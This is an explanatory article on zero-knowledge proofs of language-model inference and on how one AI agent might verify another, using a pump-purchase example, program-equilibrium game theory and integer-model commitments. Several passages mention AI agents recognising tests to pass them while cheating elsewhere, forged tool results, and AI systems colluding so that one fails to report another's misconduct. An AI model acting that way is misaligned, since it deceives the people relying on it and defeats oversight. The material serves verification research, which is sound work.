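# Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation, and whether one AI could use them to verify another's internal state

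## What it means to verify another model's internal state

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Since 2017, researchers have applied such proofs to machine learning, typically to show that a certain model produced a certain output while keeping the model itself secret. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 27 representative studies up to August 2025. Such proofs have since become feasible for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a reply came from a particular model. Its examples concern people who use, test or regulate AI, but an AI system that must decide whether to rely on another is in much the same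 position and could check the same kind of proof.

Such decisions are becoming common. AI agents are programs built on language models that act on someone's behalf. The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) reports that they already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases, among other tasks. It treats as unresolved how to confirm who or what is on the other end of a transaction. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes agents transacting at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, which would leave much of the checking to the agents themselves.

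Suppose a manufacturer's agent is buying pumps from a supplier's agent. The supplier's agent states that it runs a model version that an independent laboratory has tested for honesty, and that it knows of no defect in the pumps. The buying agent cannot inspect that model because the company that trained it keeps its weights secret. Even with the weights, running a copy could take too much hardware to be justified for this purchase. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that occupied eight data-centre graphics processors in ordinary operation, in a comparison Anthropic made. The supplier's agent is the peer in this exchange, meaning an AI system that makes claims about itself and is outside the control of the AI checking them.

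The buying agent sees only text, which is weak evidence of what the provider ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions a provider could make to save money, including a smaller model, coarser number formats, skipped layers, a shortened conversation history and a stored answer to an earlier, similar request. If the provider makes these substitutions only occasionally, the text alone doesn't reveal them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) connects the problem to an old one in the study of conflict, in which parties fight or fail to trade because neither can make a believable commitment. It suggests that AI systems may have new ways of being transparent to each other. Game theorists have studied an idealised version of this in "program games", in which each player reads the other's source code. Most of the results are theoretical, and Hammond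 and colleagues call practical mechanisms an open problem.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Some of these numbers, called weights, are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next. The weights and the sequence of operations together define the model.

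*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) tests a proof system on the open model Qwen2.5-32B. To run this model, a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a row of 5,120 numbers for each token in a table. The rows then pass through 64 layers, each of which changes them in two steps. An attention step mixes some information from the rows of earlier tokens into each row, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each row separately. The MLPs hold about 27 billion weights in total. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final row into 152,064 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The computation from input tokens to scores for the next token is called a forward pass. The program then uses a sampling rule to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply ends.

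Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the outputs of the 64 layers contain about 330 million numbers, not counting those computed inside each layer. Solberg's full record of a pass over 16,384 tokens contains about 600 billion.

Strictly speaking, a model's internal state is its weights and activations. People also use the phrase more loosely for the beliefs or plans that these numbers may encode. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from confusing the two senses.

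### Proofs and commitments

Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is red-green colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped. If the colours differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

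The game has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. It is complete because an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds. It is sound because the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, which Ben can make as small as he likes by playing more rounds. It is zero-knowledge because Ben never learns which ball is red. This follows because Ben did the swapping, so he knew each correct answer before Ana gave it and could have written the record of the whole session himself. Cryptographers generalize this in the formal definition, which calls a proof zero-knowledge if someone who knows only that the statement is true could produce a record that nobody can tell from a real one.

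A recording of the game would not convince a third person, because Ana and Ben could have staged it. A proof sent with a reply over the internet has to work without a live exchange. Usually, the prover computes the verifier's random questions by applying a hash function to the prover's messages. A hash function is a public scrambling procedure whose results the prover cannot control. Anyone can check the proof later.

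In the pump purchase, the prover is whoever operates the supplier's model, the verifier is the buying agent, and the secret is the model's weights. Peng and colleagues write the simplest version of the claim as an equation in which the model's output on the input, minus the reported output, equals zero. This equation alone establishes very little, because for any prompt and reply there are some weights that produce that reply, and a dishonest prover could make up weights to fit.

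The remedy is a commitment, a short published value that fixes secret data. It works like a sealed envelope left with a notary. The owner cannot later find different data that match the value, and a well-designed commitment also gives away nothing about what is inside. The company that trained the model publishes the commitment once, and every later proof refers to it. In the notation Solberg uses, with *C* for the commitment, *W* for the weights, *x* for the prompt, *r* for the random seed that drives the sampling and *y* for the reply, the prover claims to hold weights *W* such that

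*C* is a commitment to *W*, and *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

The proof covers only what the statement lists, so the wording must be exact. Solberg derives the seed partly from a random number that the client supplies, so that the server cannot choose a seed it likes. The statement also includes the rule for when a reply ends, since otherwise any truncated version of a genuine reply would pass. The word "hold" is needed because a commitment is far smaller than the weights, so many different sets of weights must share the same value. A proof that suitable weights exist somewhere would therefore establish almost nothing. A proof that the prover has such weights is useful because a second set that matches *C* is hard to find.

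Designers of proof systems for large models usually aim for a SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Non-interactive" and "knowledge" refer to the two points above. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and that checking it takes less computing than repeating the computation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds without the weights.

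A proof can be sound and take little compute to check, yet still reveal information about the model's weights. Solberg's Sable is not zero-knowledge because each proof opens a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client reconstruct all of them. This is harmless for an open model, but a company that used Sable to serve a secret model would gradually reveal its weights to clients.

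### Four things "verify the internal state" can mean

The buying agent might be asking any of these questions about its peer:

1. Which weights ran?
2. What were the activations on a given input?
3. Did those activations have a stated property?
4. What does the system believe, intend or plan to do?

Current systems for language models mainly address the question about weights. A positive answer shows that the supplier's agent replied with the model behind a particular commitment. That is useful only to the extent that somebody has studied the model. If the independent laboratory tested the weights behind the same commitment, its results apply to the model that answered. If nobody tested them, the buying agent has learned only which model answered. Peng and colleagues describe related proofs that could supply some of the missing information. "Verifiable testing" shows that a reported test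 score came from the committed model and the declared test data, and "verifiable training" shows that the declared training procedure produced the weights.

Activations are computed from the weights and the input, so a proof of the forward pass also covers the activations. The prover could disclose some of them with evidence that they are genuine. More often it will want to keep them secret, because activations reveal a good deal about the weights and any private text in the prompt. In that case it can publish only a commitment to them. A commitment to a few million numbers is of no use to the buying agent by itself, but it fixes which activations later claims refer to.

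Such a claim might be that, when the model wrote that it knew of no defect, a certain formula applied to the activations of layer 40 gave a result below 0.1. The formula could be a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, perhaps one that researchers trained to respond to deceptive statements. Evaluating a probe adds only a little arithmetic to the end of a long computation, so the prover could in principle add it to the statement. The buying agent would then learn the result, or only that it fell below the threshold, without seeing the activations.

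Questions about weights, activations and stated properties have answers that can be computed once the weights and the input are fixed. Whether the supplier's agent was being deceptive is a different kind of question, because "believes", "intends" and "is deceiving" have no ready-made formula. Someone has to propose one and argue from experiments that a low score goes together with honesty in this model and in similar situations. A proof can certify the score but doesn't support the claim that a low score means honesty. If that claim is wrong, a sound proof will certify a misleading score. Verifying what the system *will* do is harder still, because a proof of a forward pass covers only the input to that pass, and future inputs don't exist yet.

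Proofs therefore address the first three questions directly, and the question about beliefs, intentions and future conduct only through an added interpretation.

### Why not simply run the model again?

The obvious way to check a computation is to repeat it. If the buying agent had the weights, it could run the same prompt, compare the outputs and read any activations it liked. This usually fails for a peer of any importance, because the weights are commercial secrets, the hardware is expensive and part of the input is private. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, regard re-running large models locally as infeasible for the ordinary client. The private input presumably includes instructions from the supplier to its agent, perhaps with the lowest acceptable price, which the supplier will not show a customer.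 Song notes that re-execution works when the checker has the weights, the full text of the context and the sampling seed, but that the client of a closed model never has all three.

Even a checker with all three may fail to reproduce the original output, even when both runs were done honestly. Solberg points out that the usual floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on the software routine, the number of requests the machine handles together and the order of additions. These differences can change a token, which then changes everything after it.

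A self-report takes less computation than a replay but is much weaker evidence. The supplier's agent can state which model it runs, and the operator can digitally sign the statement. The signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true, and the signed statement comes from what Song calls "the party whose cheating we want to detect".

Hardware attestation is a more serious alternative. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement of which code it ran. Peng and colleagues rate its overhead as low. That is a large advantage over FlashProve, which by Pogorelec's figures needs 72 to 94 times as much processor time to prove a reply as the model needs to produce it. But the buying agent has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to physical leaks, and Song adds that the method is tied to particular processors.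 A proof relies on cryptographic assumptions instead, and anyone can check it later.

Attestations and proofs also certify different facts. An attestation certifies that particular code ran on a particular chip, while a proof certifies a relation between numbers. Song says explicitly that the statement proved in *FlashProve-Next* is that the prover has a valid record of the computation, whichever processor produced it. This difference hardly matters for judging a reply, since the reply is the one the committed model would give. It matters more for judging an agent that also places orders and moves money, because a valid record of one computation does not show what else the operator was running.

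### From secret weights to a trusted peer

Several conditions must all hold for a published commitment to give the buying agent a reason to trust its peer. Any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

1. Fixed weights. The commitment must belong to the model that the buying agent has reason to care about, such as the one the laboratory tested. Solberg insists that the server must never be the source of the commitment, which should come from a public registry.
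2. Exact arithmetic. A proof needs a precisely defined computation, and floating-point arithmetic does not supply one. Many systems therefore prove an integer model, a version of the network rewritten in whole numbers, and it then matters whether the operator actually serves that version.
3. Proof. The proof system must be sound, and for a secret model it must also be zero-knowledge. Its cost has to be bearable for the exchange in question.
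4. Property. Somebody must write down, as a formula, what the activations or the weights should satisfy. "Honest" will not do, but "probe score below 0.1" will.
5. Meaning. The formula must track what the buying agent wants to know, including in cases where someone had a motive to make it fail.
6. Acting system. The computation in the proof must be the one that governs what the peer does. An agent is more than a model, since it also has tools, memory and ordinary software around it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the transformer computation of a single inference. A dishonest provider could run the right model, prove it, and feed it invented results from a tool. In the pump sale, that might be a forged inspection record, which the committed model would then report in perfect good faith.

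## What AI systems could gain by checking one another

In the pump sale, the buyer and the supplier would both gain more from an honest deal than from cheating each other, but each could gain even more by cheating an honest partner. Two computer programs can sometimes avoid this problem in a program game, where each reads the other's code before acting. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes such games as a natural model of how AI agents deal with each other. The theory gives some idea of what an agent could gain by checking a peer, and of why it should not reveal everything about itself.

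### Programs that read each other

Suppose the supplier can ship sound pumps or defective ones, and the buyer can pay in full or withhold part of the price on a pretext. Honest dealing counts as cooperating, and cheating as defecting. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the buyer's listed first:

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
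|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the supplier defects, the buyer gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. The buyer therefore does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for the supplier. Both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The payoffs already include any effect on reputation.

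In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. For example, a program could cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defect. If both players submit this program, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, which makes mutual cooperation stable even between strangers who play only once.

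*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. Two agents could run the test without revealing their code, by proving that their commitments contain the same code. But the test fails if the code differs at all, so two agents from different companies would always fail it. Critch points out that even an extra comment in the code makes it fail, as does writing one copy in Python and the other in C++.

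A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so the usual remedy is to have the program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and simulate otherwise. The chain of simulations then ends after about twenty levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses how simulations multiply with more than two players, since with three, each simulation can start two more. The method also leaves the program slightly exploitable, because it will sometimes cooperate with an opponent that always defects.

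### Why cooperation on proof succeeds

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof derives what the opponent's code will do from the axioms of arithmetic. Unlike a cryptographic proof, it hides nothing, since FairBot needs the opponent's code to search for it. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because no proof exists that a defector will cooperate.

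When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to move first, which would make both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and about 95% expected defection.

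The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can see that if *C* has a proof, then *C* is true, because both programs would find the proof and act on it. The formal system in which the programs search can prove this conditional too. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C*" can also prove *C* itself. Applied to the two programs, the argument has four steps:

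1. Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to build a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose *S* is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the system can also prove that *S* is provable. Together with *S*, this yields a proof of *C*. So if *S* is provable, *C* is provable.
3. If *C* is provable, the programs find the proof and cooperate. Combined with step 2, this gives "if *S* is provable, then both programs cooperate". But that is *S*, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of *S*.
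4. Since *S* has a proof, it is provable, and it follows from *S* that both programs cooperate. The whole argument is a finite proof of *C*, which both programs can find.

The result depends on what the programs do when they find a proof. Critch and his co-authors also examine a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped, even though it looks more generous than FairBot.

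Because a real program cannot search forever, Critch's version of FairBot looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters. He shows that two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. He extends the result to pairs of different programs, even in different programming languages, provided that each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. This removes CliqueBot's main weakness. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it misses the gain from defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with the unconditional cooperator.

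These proofs are hard to find in practice because trying every string of characters takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. However, Critch and colleagues note that if the first string tried is the right proof, two such programs can finish in a fraction of a second. This suggests that the agent that wants to be trusted could supply the proof, so that the other only has to check it.

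Barasz and colleagues themselves call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that such transparency had found no practical applications. Language models can, however, reason about short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that read an opponent's program before each move, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. But a short program written by a model is much easier to analyse than the model's own billions of weights.

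In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras proposes a mechanism for AI agents that cannot read each other. Each agent declares its choice through a software wrapper that makes the declaration binding. The mechanism covers games in which cooperation is best for everyone but defection is safer for an agent that doubts the others. In these games, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection. The guarantee assumes an oracle, a source of reports that every agent has to trust instead of trusting the other agents.

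### What an agent has to hide

An agent that gives in to threats will receive more of them, so it has reason to refuse even when refusing harms it. Giving in may still be better if the threat is large enough, so a sensible policy has a threshold above which the agent yields. The agent does best if everyone else believes it never yields. An adversary that could read the agent's code would find the threshold and make a threat just above it.

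Much of an agent's code is sensitive in this way. One example is the highest price a buyer will pay. Another is the limit on how much computation an agent spends on a decision, because an adversary who knew it could construct a situation slightly too complicated for the agent to analyse. Such an agent wants to show that it will cooperate while revealing as little else as possible.

One possible method uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to run a program on encrypted data without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. Suppose the supplier's agent wants to show that its code is trustworthy. The buying agent has a program, the validator, that reads source code and returns 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't. The validator also attaches the buying agent's digital signature to the answer. The two agents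 exchange three messages:

1. The supplier's agent encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to the buying agent.
2. The buying agent runs the validator on the encrypted code. It can't read the answer, so it sends the encrypted answer to the supplier's agent.
3. The supplier's agent decrypts the answer and checks that it contains only a 0 or a 1 with a signature. It then sends the decrypted answer to the buying agent.

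The buying agent can trust the answer because the supplier's agent doesn't have the key needed to forge the signature. The check in the last step protects the supplier's agent against a validator that copies the whole source code into its answer. (Whether the encrypted code is also the code that controls the agent is a separate problem.)

The protocol has a serious flaw because the supplier's agent sees the form of the answer but not the program that produced it, and any program that returns 0 or 1 will pass the check. The buying agent could replace the validator with a program that tests whether the supplier's agent would give in to a threat of $500,000, and the supplier's agent would decrypt the answer and hand it over. Each run reveals one bit of the buying agent's choosing. If the threshold for giving in is a whole number of dollars below a million, the buying agent can find it exactly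 in twenty runs by halving the range each time.

A zero-knowledge proof of an agreed statement avoids this flaw because the owner of the code runs the test. The two agents first settle on a public test *T*. The supplier's agent, which has already published a commitment *C* to its code *W*, runs *T* on the code and proves the statement

*C* is a commitment to *W*, and *T*(*W*) = 1.

The buying agent learns only that this statement is true. It cannot substitute a question about threats, because the proof covers only this statement. If it openly asks for a proof about threats, the supplier's agent can refuse.

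The drawback of this protection is that an agent that knows the test in advance can tailor its code to pass, whereas the encrypted validator can remain secret. Such tailoring matters little for a precise test, such as whether the code ever accepts a price below a stated minimum, but it matters a great deal for a loose one, such as whether the agent is trustworthy. The supplier's agent also has to keep track of what it agrees to prove, because twenty agreed statements about its threshold would reveal as much as twenty dishonest validators.

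### Disclosure on conditions

Refusing to prove something can be informative. If a supplier could easily prove that its pumps passed a test but declines to, the buyer will suspect that they failed. Economists have shown that under a range of conditions this pressure leads parties to reveal all their private information, a result they call unraveling. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a case in which this doesn't happen.

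Two countries are close to war over a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 does not. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 will reject. If country 2 is in fact strong, they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't launch a sneak attack while it has to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection it would know where to strike, so country 2 keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead.

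DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side uses a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program is committed to revealing its own and keeping to the agreed settlement. Otherwise, the program reveals nothing to the other side and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, an equilibrium can achieve any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others punished it. That includes every efficient outcome, in which nobody could do better without making someone else worse off.

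They also construct a program that doesn't require the other side to use identical code. Like the simulating programs described earlier, it cooperates outright with a small probability ε. A player who deviates from it can gain at most

*u*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. When ε is 1%, this is about 2% of *u*.

The construction requires agents to show each other their programs, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that a program may contain the private information it is supposed to guard. They suggest keeping private data in a separate module, or putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only the agreed outputs. Zero-knowledge proofs could serve the same purpose. Country 2 could prove that its army exceeds a certain size without revealing where the weak point is, if it had a trustworthy commitment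 to the facts about its army. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that revealing only part of the private information is sometimes, but not always, enough for an efficient outcome.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Real agents will usually know something about each other, but much less than the full code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this situation, under the name "partial transparency". Instead of its opponent's code, a program receives a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the programs the opponent might be. The belief depends on which program the opponent really is but need not identify it. Under full transparency the real program has probability 1, and under no transparency the belief is the same for every opponent.

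Their experiments use eight short programs, among them FairBot under the name DupocBot, and a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measure transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes:

*t* = 1 − *H*(*B*|*S*) / log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

Here *N* is the number of programs, and *H*(*B*|*S*) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the opponent *B* after the signal *S*. With eight programs the initial uncertainty is three bits, so *t* = 0.5 means the signal supplies 1.5 bits. Each program also has a caution level. At a level of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

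At full transparency, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria with complete cooperation. To see which would prevail, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

At lower levels of transparency, cooperation appears abruptly as *t* rises. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when *t* is 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. The researchers reduced transparency in two ways, by making programs with similar behaviour hard to tell apart and by doing the same for programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

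| Caution level | Similar behaviour blurred | Similar code blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that insist on certainty need full transparency. The exact figures apply only to these eight programs, which are far simpler than a language model. They also depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Cooperation between AI systems can run against people's interests, for instance when one system is supposed to report the other's misconduct and doesn't.

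How much one agent learns about another matters less than whether the information bears on the other's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player likes, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is an agent that sees only how its peer behaves on a set of test inputs. If the peer can recognise the tests, it can pass them all and cheat on everything else. Likewise, a zero-knowledge proof about the supplier's agent gives the buying agent a reason to cooperate only if an agent that meant to cheat could not have produced it.

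## Fixing the model: commitments and exact arithmetic

Before anyone can prove that the supplier's agent used a particular model, the provider has to commit to the weights and define the arithmetic exactly, including how to round each number.

### Committing to billions of weights

The usual way to commit to a large file is a Merkle tree, which uses a hash function *H* to reduce the file to one short value. Suppose the provider cuts the weights into four pieces, *W*<sub>1</sub> to *W*<sub>4</sub>. It then computes hashes in three rounds:

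1. A hash of each piece: *h*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*W*<sub>1</sub>), and likewise *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub>.
2. A hash of each pair: *a* = *H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>) and *b* = *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>).
3. A hash of those two: *R* = *H*(*a*, *b*).

The provider publishes only *R*, the root of the tree. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the root is 32 bytes regardless of the model's size.

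If a verifier later asks for the third piece, the provider sends *W*<sub>3</sub> together with *h*<sub>4</sub> and *a*. The verifier hashes *W*<sub>3</sub>, combines the result with *h*<sub>4</sub> to get *b*, combines *a* with *b*, and compares the outcome with *R*. The verifier doesn't need the other three pieces. If the provider had altered even one weight in *W*<sub>3</sub>, the first hash would change. To still get *R*, the provider would need two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for SHA-256.

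The hashes that accompany a piece make up its path, and doubling the number of pieces adds only one hash to each path. A model with 32 billion weights, split into pieces of 1,024 weights, has about 31 million pieces, so each path has 25 hashes and takes up 800 bytes.

Real systems vary the scheme. Solberg's Sable builds its trees over an encoded copy of the weights, keeps the 128 hashes seven levels below each root, and hashes them all into the commitment. Anyone can recompute this commitment if the model is open, and it can be used for any number of proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve also has to keep the weights secret, which limits how often a provider can use one commitment. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that a commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers about 16 million requests.

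### What the root identifies

A root only identifies a set of numbers, and even a file of random numbers has one. It doesn't show who trained the model, on what data, or whether the model is any good. If the provider adjusts one weight after the laboratory's tests, the root changes and the test results no longer apply to the new model, even though the two models may behave almost identically.

Anyone, including the buying agent, can download an open model's weights and check which root belongs to them. If the weights are secret, the agent has to rely on someone who has seen them. The natural choice is the laboratory, which could compute the root from the copy it tested and publish that root with its results.

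The weights alone don't determine what a model computes, either, so Sable's registry also lists a hash of every constant outside the weights, including the tables that the model uses for steps such as softmax. A server that supplied its own tables could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. Song's commitment in *FlashProve-Next* also covers the number formats, the sampling rule and the operator's hidden prompts. Hidden prompts matter in the pump sale because a model with the correct weights could still be instructed never to mention defects. Committing to such a prompt stops the operator from changing it unnoticed, but doesn't reveal its contents to the buying agent.

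### Why the same prompt can give different replies

Computers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

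Each number in a forward pass is typically a sum of thousands of products, which a graphics processor splits into blocks and adds separately. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a graphics processor multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. This contradicts the idea that the result depends on which block finishes first.

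A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits the sums. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that batch size, which changes with the load on the server, is the primary reason nearly all services give varying answers. According to a forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt on standard software produced 80 different replies. With routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

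Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, looked for all the causes of differences between runs. Two runs agreed to the last bit when they had the same type of processor, software versions, number format, division of work among processors, and batch size. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only true randomness came from a few routines that add partial results in the order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of a small model's forward pass on several Nvidia chips. The program needed a four-gigabyte table to imitate one chip's exponential function. Floating-point inference is therefore a well-defined function, but its inputs include the chip, the software and the batch size.

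Tiny numerical differences can change which token a model picks when two tokens have almost equal scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes the same sentence with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, although it picks the highest-scoring token both times. Keeping more digits makes such changes rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found much less divergence with 32-bit numbers than with the 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16).

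### A model in whole numbers

Most proof systems avoid these difficulties by replacing the network with an integer model. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so the result no longer depends on the batch or the chip. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B is one example.

Each weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127, and the weights in each column share a scale that is a power of two. With a scale of 1/1,024, a weight of 0.0371 becomes 38. The activations that pass from layer to layer are 24-bit whole numbers. Before each multiplication by weights, the model divides each row of activations by the smallest power of two that brings the row within −127 to 127, then rounds. A row containing 3,000, −700 and 45 needs a divisor of 32 and becomes 94, −22 and 1. Multiplying by 32 again gives 3,008, −704 and 32, so the 45 has lost almost a third of its value because it shares a row with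 3,000. To limit such losses, Solberg's conversion program first applies a fixed random rotation, which spreads unusually large values over the whole row.

Some steps of a transformer use functions that have no exact whole-number form, and Sable replaces these with tables. In an attention step, the model scores the current token and each earlier one and gives each a share that grows exponentially with its score. Sable finds the highest score, subtracts every other score from it, and looks up each difference *d* in a table of

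1,024 × *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, rounded to a whole number.

The top token gets 1,024. A token whose score is lower by 1 gets 377, one lower by 2 gets 139, and any token more than about 7.6 lower gets 0. The definition specifies every entry exactly, so every computer builds the same table.

Choosing the next token works similarly. If the two sides have agreed on greedy decoding, the model takes the token with the highest score, and the definition breaks ties in favour of the lower token number. Otherwise, a table turns the scores into whole-number weights. Suppose three tokens get weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554, for a total of 6,157. The agreed seed yields a fraction, say 0.7, and 0.7 of 6,157 is about 4,310. The second token's share runs from 4,096 to 5,603, so the model has to output that token and the operator can't choose another.

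Some inputs could push intermediate values in the integer model outside their permitted range. The model is undefined for such inputs, so even an honest prover can't produce a proof. Solberg ran Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 stress-test sequences, and found no such input. A dishonest operator who knows the weights could still search for one and use it as an excuse to withhold a proof. A client can check that excuse only if the weights are open.

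### Wrap-around

Whole numbers also cause a problem, because these proof systems work in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around to zero at a chosen prime. If the prime is 97, 100 and 3 count as the same number.

A dishonest prover could exploit this wraparound. Suppose one step of the model divides 10 by 4 and drops the remainder, giving 2. The prover shows this by giving a quotient *c* and a remainder *r* between 0 and 3 such that 4*c* + *r* equals 10 modulo 97. The honest values are *c* = 2 and *r* = 2. But *c* = 26 and *r* = 3 also pass, because 4 × 26 + 3 = 107, which equals 10 modulo 97, so the prover could claim that 10 divided by 4 is 26. To prevent this, the proof must also check that *c* is at most 23. Then 4*c* + *r* cannot exceed 95, so it cannot wrap around, and only the honest answer passes.

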